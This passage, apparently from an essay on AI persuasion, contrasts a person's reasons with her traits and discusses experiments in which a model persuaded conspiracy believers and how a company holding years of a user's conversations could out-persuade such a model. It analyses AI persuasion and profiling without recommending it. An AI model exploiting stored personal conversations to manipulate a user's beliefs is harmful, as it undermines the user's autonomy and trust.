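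Unlike reasons, traits apply to every subject and change slowly. Anna's reason for opposing the flat tax is little help in predicting what she thinks of nuclear power, and that reason may change by next year. A profile can store reasons too, as the richest ones in the British experiments did, but most people will tell their reasons to anyone who asks. In the conspiracy experiments, a model with no previous contact with the participants could respond to their reasons after they had written a few sentences. A company that has kept Anna's conversations for years would have the greatest advantage over such a model on subjects where she doesn't know her own reasons or wouldn't reveal them to a persuader.
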